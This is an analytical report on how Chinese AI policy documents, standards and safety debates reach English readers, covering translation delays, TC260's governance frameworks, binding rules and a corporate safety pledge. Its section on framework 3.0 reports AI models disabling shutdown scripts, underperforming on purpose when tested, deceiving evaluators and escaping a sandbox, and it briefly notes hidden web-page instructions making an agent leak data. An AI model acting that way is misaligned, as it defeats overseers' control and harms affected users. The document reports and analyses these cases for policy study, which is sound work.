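Even a careful translation project can mislead readers by being inconsistent. CSET translated the draft of China's guidelines for AI standards in 2024 and the final text in 2025, with the same firm and the same editor. One category of standards is "security and governance" in the translated draft and "safety and governance" in the translated final text, which could lead a reader to conclude that Beijing had changed its emphasis. The translation of the final text is also inconsistent within itself, using "safety and governance"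 in one diagram and "security and governance" in the next. A footnote explains that the translator chose between the two words case by case.

### DigiChina, ChinAI and Interpret: China

DigiChina, at Stanford University, has translated and explained Chinese technology policy since 2017. Its main funder is the Ford Foundation. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a Harvard and MIT programme, gave it an earlier grant to expand an archive of key documents, which then depended on volunteer translators. The project had published more than 80 translations and analyses by the time of an undated interview with its leader, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*.

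DigiChina translated laws and policy documents that later writers rely on, with a bias towards data protection and cyber regulation. It now seems to do less. In June 2026 the newest item on its home page was from December 2025, and the featured pieces were analyses, a glossary entry and a topic guide, with no new translations among them.

ChinAI is a newsletter by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding says it began during an internship at Oxford. While researching a report there, he came across a 500-page book on AI strategy by Tencent and CAICT and started emailing translated chapters to colleagues. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, all readers get the same issues, and those who can afford it leave a tip. Readers also vote on what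 Ding translates next, and they chose that CAICT report by a wide margin.

ChinAI has passed its 350th issue and has outlasted better-funded efforts, but Ding's time and taste limit what it covers. He told McKinsey that he picks pieces he enjoyed reading, and he has argued that "arms race" is the wrong description of competition in AI. He likes what he calls "unsexy AI" and once translated an article on using computer vision to inspect knives in a factory. In *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, he wrote that he had gone through only half of the 40 pages of CAICT's November 2025 safety report.

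Interpret: China chooses small sets of texts on a theme and asks specialists to comment on them. Arcesati and Creemers based their account of Chinese views on AI risk on one such set of four documents. This method gives readers context that a translation alone lacks, but whoever chooses the texts also decides what the debate is about.

### Newsletters that summarize

Concordia AI, in Beijing, selects only material on safety, and its newsletter is the most regular of these sources. Between 10 September and 29 October 2026, Concordia published four numbered briefs and a long analysis of open-weight models. Their subjects included a new version of TC260's governance framework and ByteDance's safety department. The briefs summarize documents instead of translating them, so English readers learn of a text quickly but cannot check its wording.

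Concordia AI also takes part in the field it covers. It hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and in July 2026 it launched a new version of its own platform for monitoring the risks of AI models. This position gives it reasons to notice Chinese concern about extreme risks, and it has to keep working in Beijing. Its staff also see things that nobody in Washington would. The newsletter reports bad news as well, and in May 2026 it carried the finding that models' safety against loss of control was stagnating.

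The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit that promotes international cooperation on extreme AI risks, also publishes the China AI Bulletin, which it introduced in *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*. Concordia AI and the Safe AI Forum lean towards evidence that cooperation is possible, while CSET leans towards evidence of competition and control. A reader who follows only one side will get a consistent picture that may be incomplete.

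### How long a translation takes

CSET prints the dates of the original and its translation, so outsiders can measure the delay. For generative AI rules and related standards, CSET (2025) lists five pairs of dates, and the title pages of individual translations give five more. CSET (2022) adds four documents from Russia.

| Document | Original | CSET translation | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | | | |
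| Generative AI safety requirements, first draft | 11 Oct 2023 | 8 Nov 2023 | 28 |
| Generative AI safety requirements, TC260 technical document | 29 Feb 2024 | 4 Apr 2024 | 35 |
| AI standards guidelines, draft | 18 Jan 2024 | 12 Jun 2024 | 146 |
| Generative AI safety standard, draft | 17 May 2024 | 5 Dec 2024 | 202 |
| AI ethics review measures, draft | 7 Aug 2025 | 12 May 2026 | 278 |
| Generative AI safety standard, final | 30 Jun 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 332 |
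| AI standards guidelines, final | 2 Jul 2024 | 1 Oct 2025 | 456 |
| Science and technology ethics review measures | 8 Oct 2023 | 3 Apr 2025 | 543 |
| Data annotation standard, draft | 3 Apr 2024 | 28 Oct 2025 | 573 |
| Training data standard, draft | 3 Apr 2024 | 7 Nov 2025 | 583 |
| **Russia** | | | |
| National AI strategy | 10 Oct 2019 | 28 Oct 2019 | 18 |
| Draft resolutions on AI subsidies | 17 Jan 2021 | 31 Mar 2021 | 73 |
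| Notice on the development of AI | 4 Dec 2019 | 31 Mar 2021 | 483 |
| Think-tank index of Russian AI | Apr 2021 | 6 Dec 2021 | about 8 months |

The ten Chinese documents took a median of about ten months to reach English, but the range is more informative. Two relevant texts appeared three days apart in October 2023. TC260's draft on generative AI reached English in four weeks, while the rules that created ethics committees for risky research took a year and a half, until CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). Chatbots were getting most of the attention at the time, and an English reader in 2023 could hardly have guessed that the ethics rules would become the basis for the AI-specific ones.

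The time it takes to translate a document cannot explain delays like these. CSET finished three of the most delayed translations, the final guidelines and the two draft standards on data, within six weeks of one another in autumn 2025, shortly before it published a snapshot on the subject. Two of the Russian documents have the same translation date, although they came out more than a year apart. Documents seem to go untranslated until somebody decides that they belong to a topic worth covering.

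The effect of a translation delay depends on the document. CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) translated the draft guidelines only twenty days before the final text came out in Chinese, and more than four months after the public could comment on them. For the next fifteen months, CSET offered only the draft. Both versions, however, set the same main targets: more than 50 new AI standards by 2026, over 1,000 companies putting standards into practice, and Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards. The final text, translated in CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025), adds a seventh category of standards, on using AI in manufacturing, and drops a target for the share of technical and applied projects. Anyone who relied on the draft to understand the guidelines on AI safety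 would have been roughly right.

The generative AI standard is a more serious case. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), appeared almost seven months later. Until then, CSET's readers had the May 2024 draft. According to the translation's introduction, the final text has much more detail on procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted material out of training data.

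The sample is small, and CSET chose all of it, largely from documents it later considered noteworthy. The table understates the problem because it leaves out documents that CSET never translated, which have no delay to measure. It also overstates some delays, because others often translate a document before CSET does.

### A same-day version and an edited one

An English translation of China's draft rules on ethics reviews for AI shows the trade-off between speed and completeness. The newsletter Geopolitechs published *China Releases Draft AI Technology Ethics Rules for Public Comment* on the day the industry ministry released the rules, with what it called a full English translation. The translation includes the first eleven articles, but from Article 12 on it compresses whole groups of articles into a sentence or two.

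The rules require universities, companies and research institutes to submit risky AI projects to an ethics committee. Projects on a special list also need a second review by outside experts. The list covers highly autonomous systems used where safety is at stake, systems that strongly affect people's behaviour or emotions, and models able to mobilize public opinion. The newsletter's summary of Articles 21 to 26 mentions the second review and then "alignment with other regulatory measures".

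That last phrase obscures an exemption. Article 26 of the complete text, CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), lets a project skip the second review if it already falls under registration or licensing rules that make ethics a condition of approval, and gives generative AI services as an example. China's chatbot registration regime targets services that can shape public opinion, so the exemption could remove much of one of the three categories on the list. A reader of the same-day version would think the draft was stricter than it was.

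The complete text, however, came out 39 days after the final rules had replaced the draft. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) reports that the ministry and nine other agencies issued those rules on 3 April 2026. The delay may also be a little shorter than the table suggests, because MLex's *China moves to sharpen ethical rules for AI research, development* (2025), a report from a subscription news service, dates from 26 August, almost three weeks after CSET's date for the source.

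The two versions also introduce the draft differently. CSET's headnote says that the reviews must confirm that a technology does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". Geopolitechs calls the draft a set of "ethical safety rules" that puts fairness, safety, responsibility and transparency first. The draft's article on scope lists human health, human dignity, the environment, public order and sustainable development. CSET interprets "public order" as the party's order, which is reasonable given the category about public opinion, while Geopolitechs leaves politics out. An official who read only one of these introductions would learn about either censorship or hazards, depending on which one it was.

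### The share nobody has counted

Nobody appears to have counted what share of the relevant Chinese, Russian or Arabic documents reaches English. The translation projects list what they have translated, but not what they considered and decided not to translate. Without a total, no figure supports a claim that most of these documents are available in English, or that most are missing.

Standards are easier to count than speeches or scholars' essays because they carry official numbers. In April 2025, China issued three national standards on the safety of generative AI: a general one, one on data annotation and one on training data. By the end of May 2026, CSET had translated the final text of one. As of December 2025, eight months after the other two were approved, it had not been able to start on them because it had seen no public copy of either.

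The Chinese government aims to set more than 50 AI standards by 2026. CSET produces perhaps forty translations a year on everything from electronics to education, so it could not keep up with the standards without dropping other subjects. Most of the standards cover topics such as chips and data formats and have no bearing on AI safety, but someone who reads Chinese has to look at them to know that.

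### Getting at the originals

CSET says that China's standards body has taken "a step backward in transparency" by holding back full texts for months. In spring 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese database of scholarly papers, also cut off many foreign subscribers from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. American press reports at the time linked part of the tightening to think-tank studies, including CSET's, that had used open Chinese sources to describe links between companies and the army. Research based on open sources can therefore lead to restrictions on them. CSET still works from Chinese procurement records, and it archives a copy of each document it translates in case a ministry takes the page down.

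Some Chinese government websites also refuse connections from abroad. *China Studies in 2026* (Chang, 2026), a presentation for librarians by an officer of an American grant programme, uses the phrase "a fragile foundation" in discussing research access across the field.

Fewer American students are learning the languages needed to read what translation projects leave out. The Modern Language Association's census of American colleges found that enrolment in both Chinese and Russian fell by about a seventh between 2016 and 2021, and enrolment in Arabic by more than a quarter. In 2025 the US Department of Education withheld that year's grants for the university centres and fellowships that support much advanced language study. The effect on AI analysis is hard to judge, since the field needs only dozens of expert readers. But the supply of such readers depends a good deal on chance. Ding, for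 example, was born in Shanghai, moved to Iowa at three and kept up his Chinese in weekend classes that his parents insisted on.

### The Open Translation Center bill

US Representatives Joaquin Castro and Mike Gallagher have tried twice to rebuild something like FBIS. *Congressman Castro Introduces Bipartisan Bill* (2021), from Castro's office, announced the first attempt that July, with two further sponsors. The second came in April 2024, when Senator Tammy Baldwin introduced a companion bill.

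The US Senate's *Open Translation Center Authorization Act* would have set up a federally funded centre to translate foreign documents and post them on a public website. It would have authorized $85 million for the first year and $80 million for each of the next four. The centre would have translated speeches, party and military journals, documents of state-owned companies and social media posts, and added notes on institutions, leaders and recurring phrases. It could have used AI to speed up the work, but would have had to review each translation for accuracy before publishing it.

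Copyright would have remained a problem. When the centre judged that it could not lawfully publish a text, it would have given the translation to government staff and contractors, and the public might have received only a summary. This would have restored part of the division that began in 2014.

The Secretary of State and the Director of National Intelligence would each have appointed two of the Open Translation Center's five board members, and the Register of Copyrights the fifth. The bill's sponsors also wanted the CIA to co-sponsor the centre. Board members were to act independently, but a centre with these ties to the State Department and intelligence agencies would probably have seen China mainly as a rival. *Castro, Gallagher, Baldwin Introduce Open Translation Center Act* (2024), a press release from Joaquin Castro's office, quotes Gallagher on "our adversaries" and Castro on competitors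 who know more about Americans than Americans know about them. The release mentions Russia, but the bill names only China and leaves the choice of other countries to the board. The bill required the centre to build expertise in the languages on a State Department list of critical languages, which includes Arabic, but it did not guarantee that the centre would translate anything from an Arab country.

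Neither chamber of Congress voted on the proposal for an Open Translation Center. The House bill, *To establish the Open Translation Center, and for other purposes* (US House of Representatives, 2024), went to the Committee on Foreign Affairs. The Senate version did not get past the Committee on Foreign Relations, according to LegiList's *Open Translation Center Authorization Act* (2024). Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and there is no sign of a successor.

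### Whether machine translation has closed the gap

In 2014 the CIA argued that people could use machine translation instead. That argument was weak then but is much stronger now. Even the free tools in Mokry's study revealed nearly all the differences between Chinese originals and official English versions. Language models have improved a great deal since, and can now translate a 40-page Chinese standard into fluent English within minutes.

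Machine translations of political and legal texts read fluently, but their accuracy is less certain. The best-known annual contest, at the Conference on Machine Translation, has recently tested systems on news, literature, speech and social media. Good results there are encouraging, but party decisions and technical standards pose different difficulties because so much depends on fixed phrases and small departures from them. For ordinary passages in a regulation, translation is probably no longer the main obstacle.

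Finding a text is a separate task from translating it. A model cannot translate the two data standards that nobody has published, and even when a text is public, somebody has to know that it exists or think of asking. CSET's translation of the final generative AI standard, which was uploaded in mid-2025, still took eleven months even though good machine translation was available. Editing accounted for part of that time. Anyone abroad could have downloaded the Chinese file in July 2025 and run it through a model, and people who knew the standard's number no doubt did.

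Judging a text's weight is harder still. The ethics draft encourages "social organizations" to help write ethical standards for AI. The English phrase suggests independent charities or campaign groups, but CSET's note explains that every such body in China has to register with the government, and that the party or a state agency oversees it. Without the note, the translation would be correct but would mislead readers about who writes the standards. A good language model will explain this if asked, but the phrase looks so ordinary that few readers would ask. Fluent output may even make this worse, since clumsy English at least prompts readers to be careful.

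### Traffic in the other direction

In the McKinsey conversation, the hosts compare the flow of information about AI to a one-way mirror. Many Chinese developers read and write papers in English, while few Western developers can read work in Chinese. The same is true of essays on AI risk.

AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines how mainland Chinese media covered four American essays about very powerful AI. Its author, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, collected 61 primary sources. "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, each drew more than 20 articles and probably over a million readers. "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner, drew 13 articles, and "Superintelligence Strategy", which Eric Schmidt co-wrote, drew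 six articles. A popular WeChat account summarized Amodei's essay the day after it came out.

The author classed 85 percent of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay. The author describes the overall pattern as sympathetic engagement, but the figure doesn't support so strong a claim, because a summary written to attract traffic would also count as neutral. All four essays had been widely discussed in English, so the study cannot show how much ordinary Western safety research reaches readers elsewhere.

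Rivalry between the United States and China is central to all four essays, yet only 43 percent of the sources mentioned it. The share was 60 percent for "AI 2027" and 18 percent for Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a financial news service, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm's version replaced the party's name with "large state entities". The author thinks that writers and editors made most of these cuts themselves, because the originals are freely accessible in China and some sources did discuss the sensitive parts.

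Early Chinese coverage of "AI 2027" also left things out. An article on two mainstream news sites gave a timeline with every reference to China removed. Several writers said the 71-page report had 76 pages, evidently copying one another. Of nine Chinese items from the first days after the report's release in April 2025, most had few views. The exception was a thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, which passed 155,000 views and in which many contributors objected to the report's treatment of China. A complete translation by Google's Gemini 2.5 had 105 views. A familiar outlet or a lively argument did much more to draw readers to the report than a full translation did, and the same is probably true of English readers and Chinese standards.

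Because of cuts in the Chinese versions, Chinese readers see American authors who worry about AI and seem less hostile to Beijing than they are. The softening that Mokry found in official English translations makes China's ambitions seem milder than they do in the Chinese text. Officials from the two countries could therefore each come to a meeting on AI risks with too friendly a picture of the other side.

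## Chinese state documents and technical standards

TC260, China's main writer of AI safety standards, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, each time with an official English text. Foreign readers could therefore learn how it describes loss of control without waiting for a translation. This makes the framework a useful case for asking what Chinese-language sources add when an English text is available. Most of what they add is outside the document, in the binding rules that apply alongside it and in what officials and scholars told Chinese audiences about it.

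### Three versions of one framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* came out on 9 September 2024, during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the framework divided risks into flaws in the technology, dangers in its application, and indirect effects on society, as later versions also do. It classed help with nuclear or biochemical weapons as an application risk. It listed AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control last, as an extreme case of the indirect effects.

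Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe its passage on weapons as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI models absorb during training knowledge that has military uses. TC260 feared that extremists could reach such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. One of its remedies was to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training, which limits what a model memorizes but does little to stop it from retrieving documents that contain the same information.

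Version 2.0 addresses loss of control in a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, the first of which requires that humans keep the final decision. It suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The English text also uses "loss of control" in its warning about weapons, where it means that dangerous knowledge spreads to the wrong people, so a search for the phrase in English will find two different risks.

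Version 2.0 also contained what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. TC260 pointed out that defects in a base model spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious models. It proposed assessing the spread of such flaws more thoroughly, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* appeared on 14 September 2026 as a single file, with 48 numbered pages of Chinese followed by the English. In the preface, TC260 describes AI as already showing signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement (自我递归提升). It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. In the opening principles, it calls for research into consensus norms on catastrophic risks,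 without singling out weapons, and for timely action on risks to human survival.

The most significant change since version 1.0 is that TC260 now lists behaviour related to loss of control among the flaws of existing models, while still listing loss of control itself among the indirect effects. The behaviour includes acquiring system permissions without authorization, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing instructions. A box gives examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports. Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, and others performed worse on purpose once they recognized a test. In another case, a model trying to raise its test score broke out of its isolated environment into a real outside system. TC260 names no company, but the last example resembles the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. METR, an independent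 evaluator, found that hundreds of OpenAI agents had taken part in that break-in.

Version 3.0 describes weaknesses of both open-weight and closed models. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and its developer cannot fix every copy. The company behind a closed model has sole control of its safeguards, and outsiders can hardly audit them. Both points are fair, but they also suit a country whose companies mostly publish their weights while the leading American companies do not, so this balanced treatment is weak evidence of how worried TC260 is.

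### What Chinese readers get beyond the English text

Some of the difference is in the wording. Principle 1.5 of version 3.0 calls for systems of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应). The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI uses the last three terms in the same order. A Chinese official would probably recognize the phrase and understand that TC260 was carrying out the leadership's line, which gives the principle more weight than voluntary guidance usually has. An English reader can make the connection only if the translators of the two documents happened to choose similar words.

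The official English is not fully consistent either. Its table of contents uses "secondary" for 衍生 (yansheng) risks in the chapter that classifies them and "derivative" in the chapter on countermeasures. The inconsistency is harmless here, but CSET's translators introduced the same kind with "safety" and "security".

Chinese readers also get a good deal of explanation of the framework from state media. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the release notice on the state news agency Xinhua's website, lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's centre for data and technology support as bodies that helped TC260 write the framework. Officials from both then spoke to state television, in an item reposted as *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) on 央广网, China National Radio's website. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC centre said that compliance testing had gaps and that China urgently needed routine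 professional tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for how well safety guardrails work.

The regulator's own technical staff openly admitted this two years after version 1.0. The admission also affects how to read the framework's longer lists of countermeasures, many of which depend on tests of this kind. Li Yangchun of the academy said the intended arrangement is for companies to assess themselves, third parties to verify the results, and regulators to carry out spot checks.

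华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces another television interview, about the framework's legal force. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, agreed that the framework is not mandatory but called it a yardstick (标尺) that regulators can hold companies to. The interviewer said that version 3.0 sets out forbidden conduct in downloading and using open-source models, and draws red lines. Wen's answer suggests that a company that crossed a red line in this voluntary document would break no law but would have trouble with its regulator.

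English coverage sometimes picks up this commentary. Sheehan and Singer drew on a Chinese explainer of version 2.0 by Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who considered its treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes. China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, reported Hong's view that the framework must guard against runaway risks to human survival. It is mildly reassuring that what Hong wrote for Chinese readers agrees with what the newspaper chose to report to foreigners.

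### For whom TC260 writes

Sheehan and Singer ask whether the framework is mainly diplomacy or mainly a plan for China's own regulators. Its official English translation and calls for international cooperation point to diplomacy. But TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic event in the week before the UN General Assembly, where China launched a different AI initiative. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 also drafted a plan of the domestic standards needed to implement it, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organizations to help draft a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the audience is mainly domestic, and the follow-up work strongly supports this, because foreigners would hardly notice a drafting call.

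Version 3.0 came out shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in late September 2026. The summit probably did not determine the date, since TC260 had released the earlier versions at the same event and time of year, but it may have affected the wording.

### The quieter record

Other official texts on AI risk drew less attention abroad. On 27 November 2025, the State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control in Chinese and English. It describes the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, as "increasingly prominent". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, it appears to be the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight that risk. A white paper sets out the government's position and creates no duties for companies, but it represents the state far more clearly than a standards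 committee can.

The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention risks from AI. Concordia AI plausibly suggests that Beijing wanted to publicize a workshop on AI and chemical safety that it had hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Chinese government bodies have raised the biological and nuclear risks elsewhere. The omission is equally visible in both languages, but an analyst who read only the white paper could wrongly conclude that Beijing worries only about AI's chemical risks.

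On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced a working group on AI safety, WG9. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* explains that this work previously belonged to a group that also covered subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. Its four vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency response centre, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state centre that evaluates information security. At the first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks, the dangers of the most capable models, and for countries to recognize one another's test results.

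Four days later, TC260 listed six priorities for 2026: grading the risks of AI applications, assessing the maturity of companies' safety practices, human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails, and data protection. None is specifically about biological weapons or loss of control, though work on agents could include the latter. The committee's programme therefore gives a rather different impression from the chair's speech, and is the better guide to the standards companies will soon face.

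A 90-page TC260 report on agents, published that spring, is similar. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) counts 11 threats in it, mostly near-term ones such as data leaks and unauthorized tool use. The report also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI takes as a sign of some concern about loss of human control. TC260 wants six of eight proposed standards within one to two years. Concordia AI has since joined WG9, which should make it better informed and may make it a little more reluctant to criticize the group.

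The agent report followed a public scare over OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread rapidly in China. The industry ministry warned in February 2026 that some versions were risky. In March, the emergency response centre warned that instructions hidden in web pages could trick the agent into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security, an intelligence ministry, then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (安全养殖手册), a joke on the agent's nickname, which passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. Because the manual was written in Chinese for ordinary users, with no foreign audience in mind, it is better evidence of domestic concern than most conference speeches, though the concern was about leaks and misinformation, not about machines escaping human control.

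The highest-ranking of these statements came from a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, chaired by Premier Li Qiang on 29 June 2026. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) translates it as calling for "holding the bottom line on AI safety" and for better rules on ethics, testing and certification. Trivium, a consultancy that sells its analysis to subscribers, concluded that Beijing was preparing to "gate model releases". The quoted wording supports the expectation of more testing, but Trivium inferred that the state will block models that fail. That inference is reasonable because public chatbots in China already need approval before launch. It is unclear whether new tests would cover dangerous capabilities or mainly the harms that regulators already check for.

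In September 2026, the CAC flagged loss of control and the risks where AI meets biology, according to the headline of Concordia AI's 10 September brief. The warning matters because the CAC enforces China's content rules, and sceptics usually cite it as proof that anquan means censorship. However, the warning is not a rule, and the CAC's binding regulations have been about other things.

English-language analysis took up most of these texts quickly:

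| Document | Date | Authority | English-language analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 | 9 Sep 2024 | Voluntary guidance | Geopolitechs, same day |
| Framework 2.0 | 15 Sep 2025 | Voluntary guidance | Sheehan and Singer, 31 days later |
| Arms control white paper | 27 Nov 2025 | Government policy statement | Concordia AI, that winter |
| Creation of WG9 | 20 Mar 2026 | Committee decision | Concordia AI, within weeks |
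| Agent safety report | Spring 2026 | Research for future standards | Concordia AI, that spring |
| State Council meeting | 29 Jun 2026 | Cabinet direction to ministries | Trivium China, 2 days later |
| CAC warnings | By 10 Sep 2026 | Regulator's statement | Concordia AI, 10 Sep |
| Framework 3.0 | 14 Sep 2026 | Voluntary guidance | Concordia AI, 9 days later |

These summaries came out much faster than CSET's translations. But nearly all the recent entries depend on two specialist organizations, one of which charges for access. An official in London or Washington who reads neither could easily have missed everything between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework.

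### What the binding rules are about

None of the three frameworks is binding. The rules that do bind companies mostly cover other risks, so someone who read only the frameworks would get a misleading picture of what Chinese regulators enforce.

In April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions, in force since 15 July. It bans virtual partners for minors and requires a parent's consent for users under 14. Its protection for users at risk of suicide is weaker than the draft's. The draft would have required a person to take over the conversation. The agencies replaced this with "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. By contrast, ministries strengthened the rules on AI ethics reviews by deleting the phrase "where conditions permit" from the draft's requirement that institutions set up ethics committees.

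Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added AI without creating any new obligations for its developers. The courts may end up imposing more. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion of the Supreme People's Court under which a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care, relative to users, as their systems become more autonomous. This gives companies a legal reason to keep agents under control, but few people who study AI safety would think to read the document.

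The 2025 standard on the safety of generative AI services is formally voluntary, but through the registration regime it has the most influence on what Chinese chatbots do. Alex Colville's July 2025 analysis for China Media Project describes the standard's list of 31 "main safety risks", which begins with violations of "core socialist values", the party's official moral code. These violations include undermining national unity and endangering national security. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and type of content the service offers, and update it at least once a month.

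Colville also examined a set of sample questions that its sellers marketed as a supplement to the standard. A body with a key role in drafting the standard helped write them. Some test whether a model recognizes advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Others treat Taiwan's democratization as undermining national unity, or unfavourable foreign opinion of China as a risk to national security. The questions are probably a good indication of how the drafters expected companies to apply the standard, although they are not part of it and are not binding.

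Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek answered with a statement that the government works hard to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's model named some programmes and praised the government's own. The test covered only three chatbots and one published question, but the results are what one would expect from the standard.

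China's binding AI requirements largely omit extreme risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted frontier risks in China's plans for technical standards, but *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the final standards issued that spring continued to focus on current harms. TC260's September 2025 guidelines on responding to AI incidents do not explicitly address frontier risks either. The committee has written about loss of control for two years but has not yet created a test for it that companies must pass.

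This could have innocent explanations, since nobody has a settled way to measure loss of control and regulators generally start with harms they can define. But the same regulators defined 31 other risks in detail, which suggests that political content matters more to them. Sheehan and Singer, who are relatively optimistic, also describe control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules and do not expect that to change.

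Parts of the framework itself weigh against an overly generous reading. The principles of version 3.0 make innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). Its list of risks includes countries using export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software, an obvious reference to the United States. A foreign reader who treats every risk on the list as a shared concern is including a complaint about American policy.

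Beijing's public reaction to proposals for a slowdown fits the same priorities. In September 2026, the month of the CAC's warnings and of version 3.0, several heads of American AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced models. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". A reader of the ministry's statement alone might conclude that Beijing thinks the dangers are invented, or from TC260's text alone that it would welcome a pause. Together, the texts better support the reading that the Chinese government regards loss of control as a real risk that it should manage while building as fast as it can.

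### The seventeen companies

The pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 remains the most disputed text in this area. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu, Huawei and a ByteDance subsidiary. Their commitments included testing their models, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Singer saw in the pledge "a surprising consensus" with Western developers on catastrophic risk, while China Media Project suspects that the companies mainly meant political safety.

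The text of the pledge partly supports Singer, because Western companies also promise the practices in it. But the 2025 standard requires red-teaming too, with a bank of questions on topics such as national unity, so a company's promise to red-team its models doesn't show which harms it will look for. Singer's evidence shows that the signatories and Western companies agree on procedure. Showing that they agree on catastrophic risk would take more evidence, such as published tests for deception or for help with weapons.

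Colville's case is strongest on enforcement. The standard is enforced through chatbot registration, whereas no regulator checks whether companies keep their pledges, so if the two conflicted, companies would follow the standard. His argument about meaning is weaker. It rests on the overlap between the pledge's signatories and the contributors to the standard. But two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan also contributed to the standard, so the same people may work on political content for the regulator and on catastrophic risk with foreign colleagues. The standard also governs services offered to the public, so it would not cover everything a laboratory might test.

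English readers could not easily judge this dispute. Until CSET translated the final standard, they could compare the pledge only with the standard's draft and Colville's description.

Evidence from Chinese testers partly supports each side. CAICT, which evaluates many of these companies' models, acknowledged in November 2025 that Chinese evaluations concentrate on domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones emphasize frontier risks. In February 2026 it added deception and loss of control to its own benchmark, though the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list. That same month, 13 Chinese companies signed a further set of commitments on the safety of agents, which is harder to reduce to political content.

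The companies' later conduct is probably better evidence than the wording of the pledge. Concordia AI's brief of 10 September 2026 noted a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model. Concern about the model's political answers is an unlikely reason for this, since a company must satisfy the CAC on those before launching a chatbot in China. Worry about hacking or other misuse is more likely, although a shortage of computing power could also explain it. Zhipu signed the December pledge and makes the chatbot that told Colville there was no such thing as a "democratization process" in Taiwan.

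## Chinese academic debate and laboratory publications

Scientists in China can speak more freely than ministries about their worries over AI, at least where the party has not settled its own view, but they mostly do so in Chinese. In June 2025 Thomas Mahnken, of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments in Washington, told a congressional hearing that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC about all the risks". Karson Elmgren's Logogram essay on Chinese scientists quotes the remark as an example of what people who don't read Chinese tend to assume.

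### Three senior scientists

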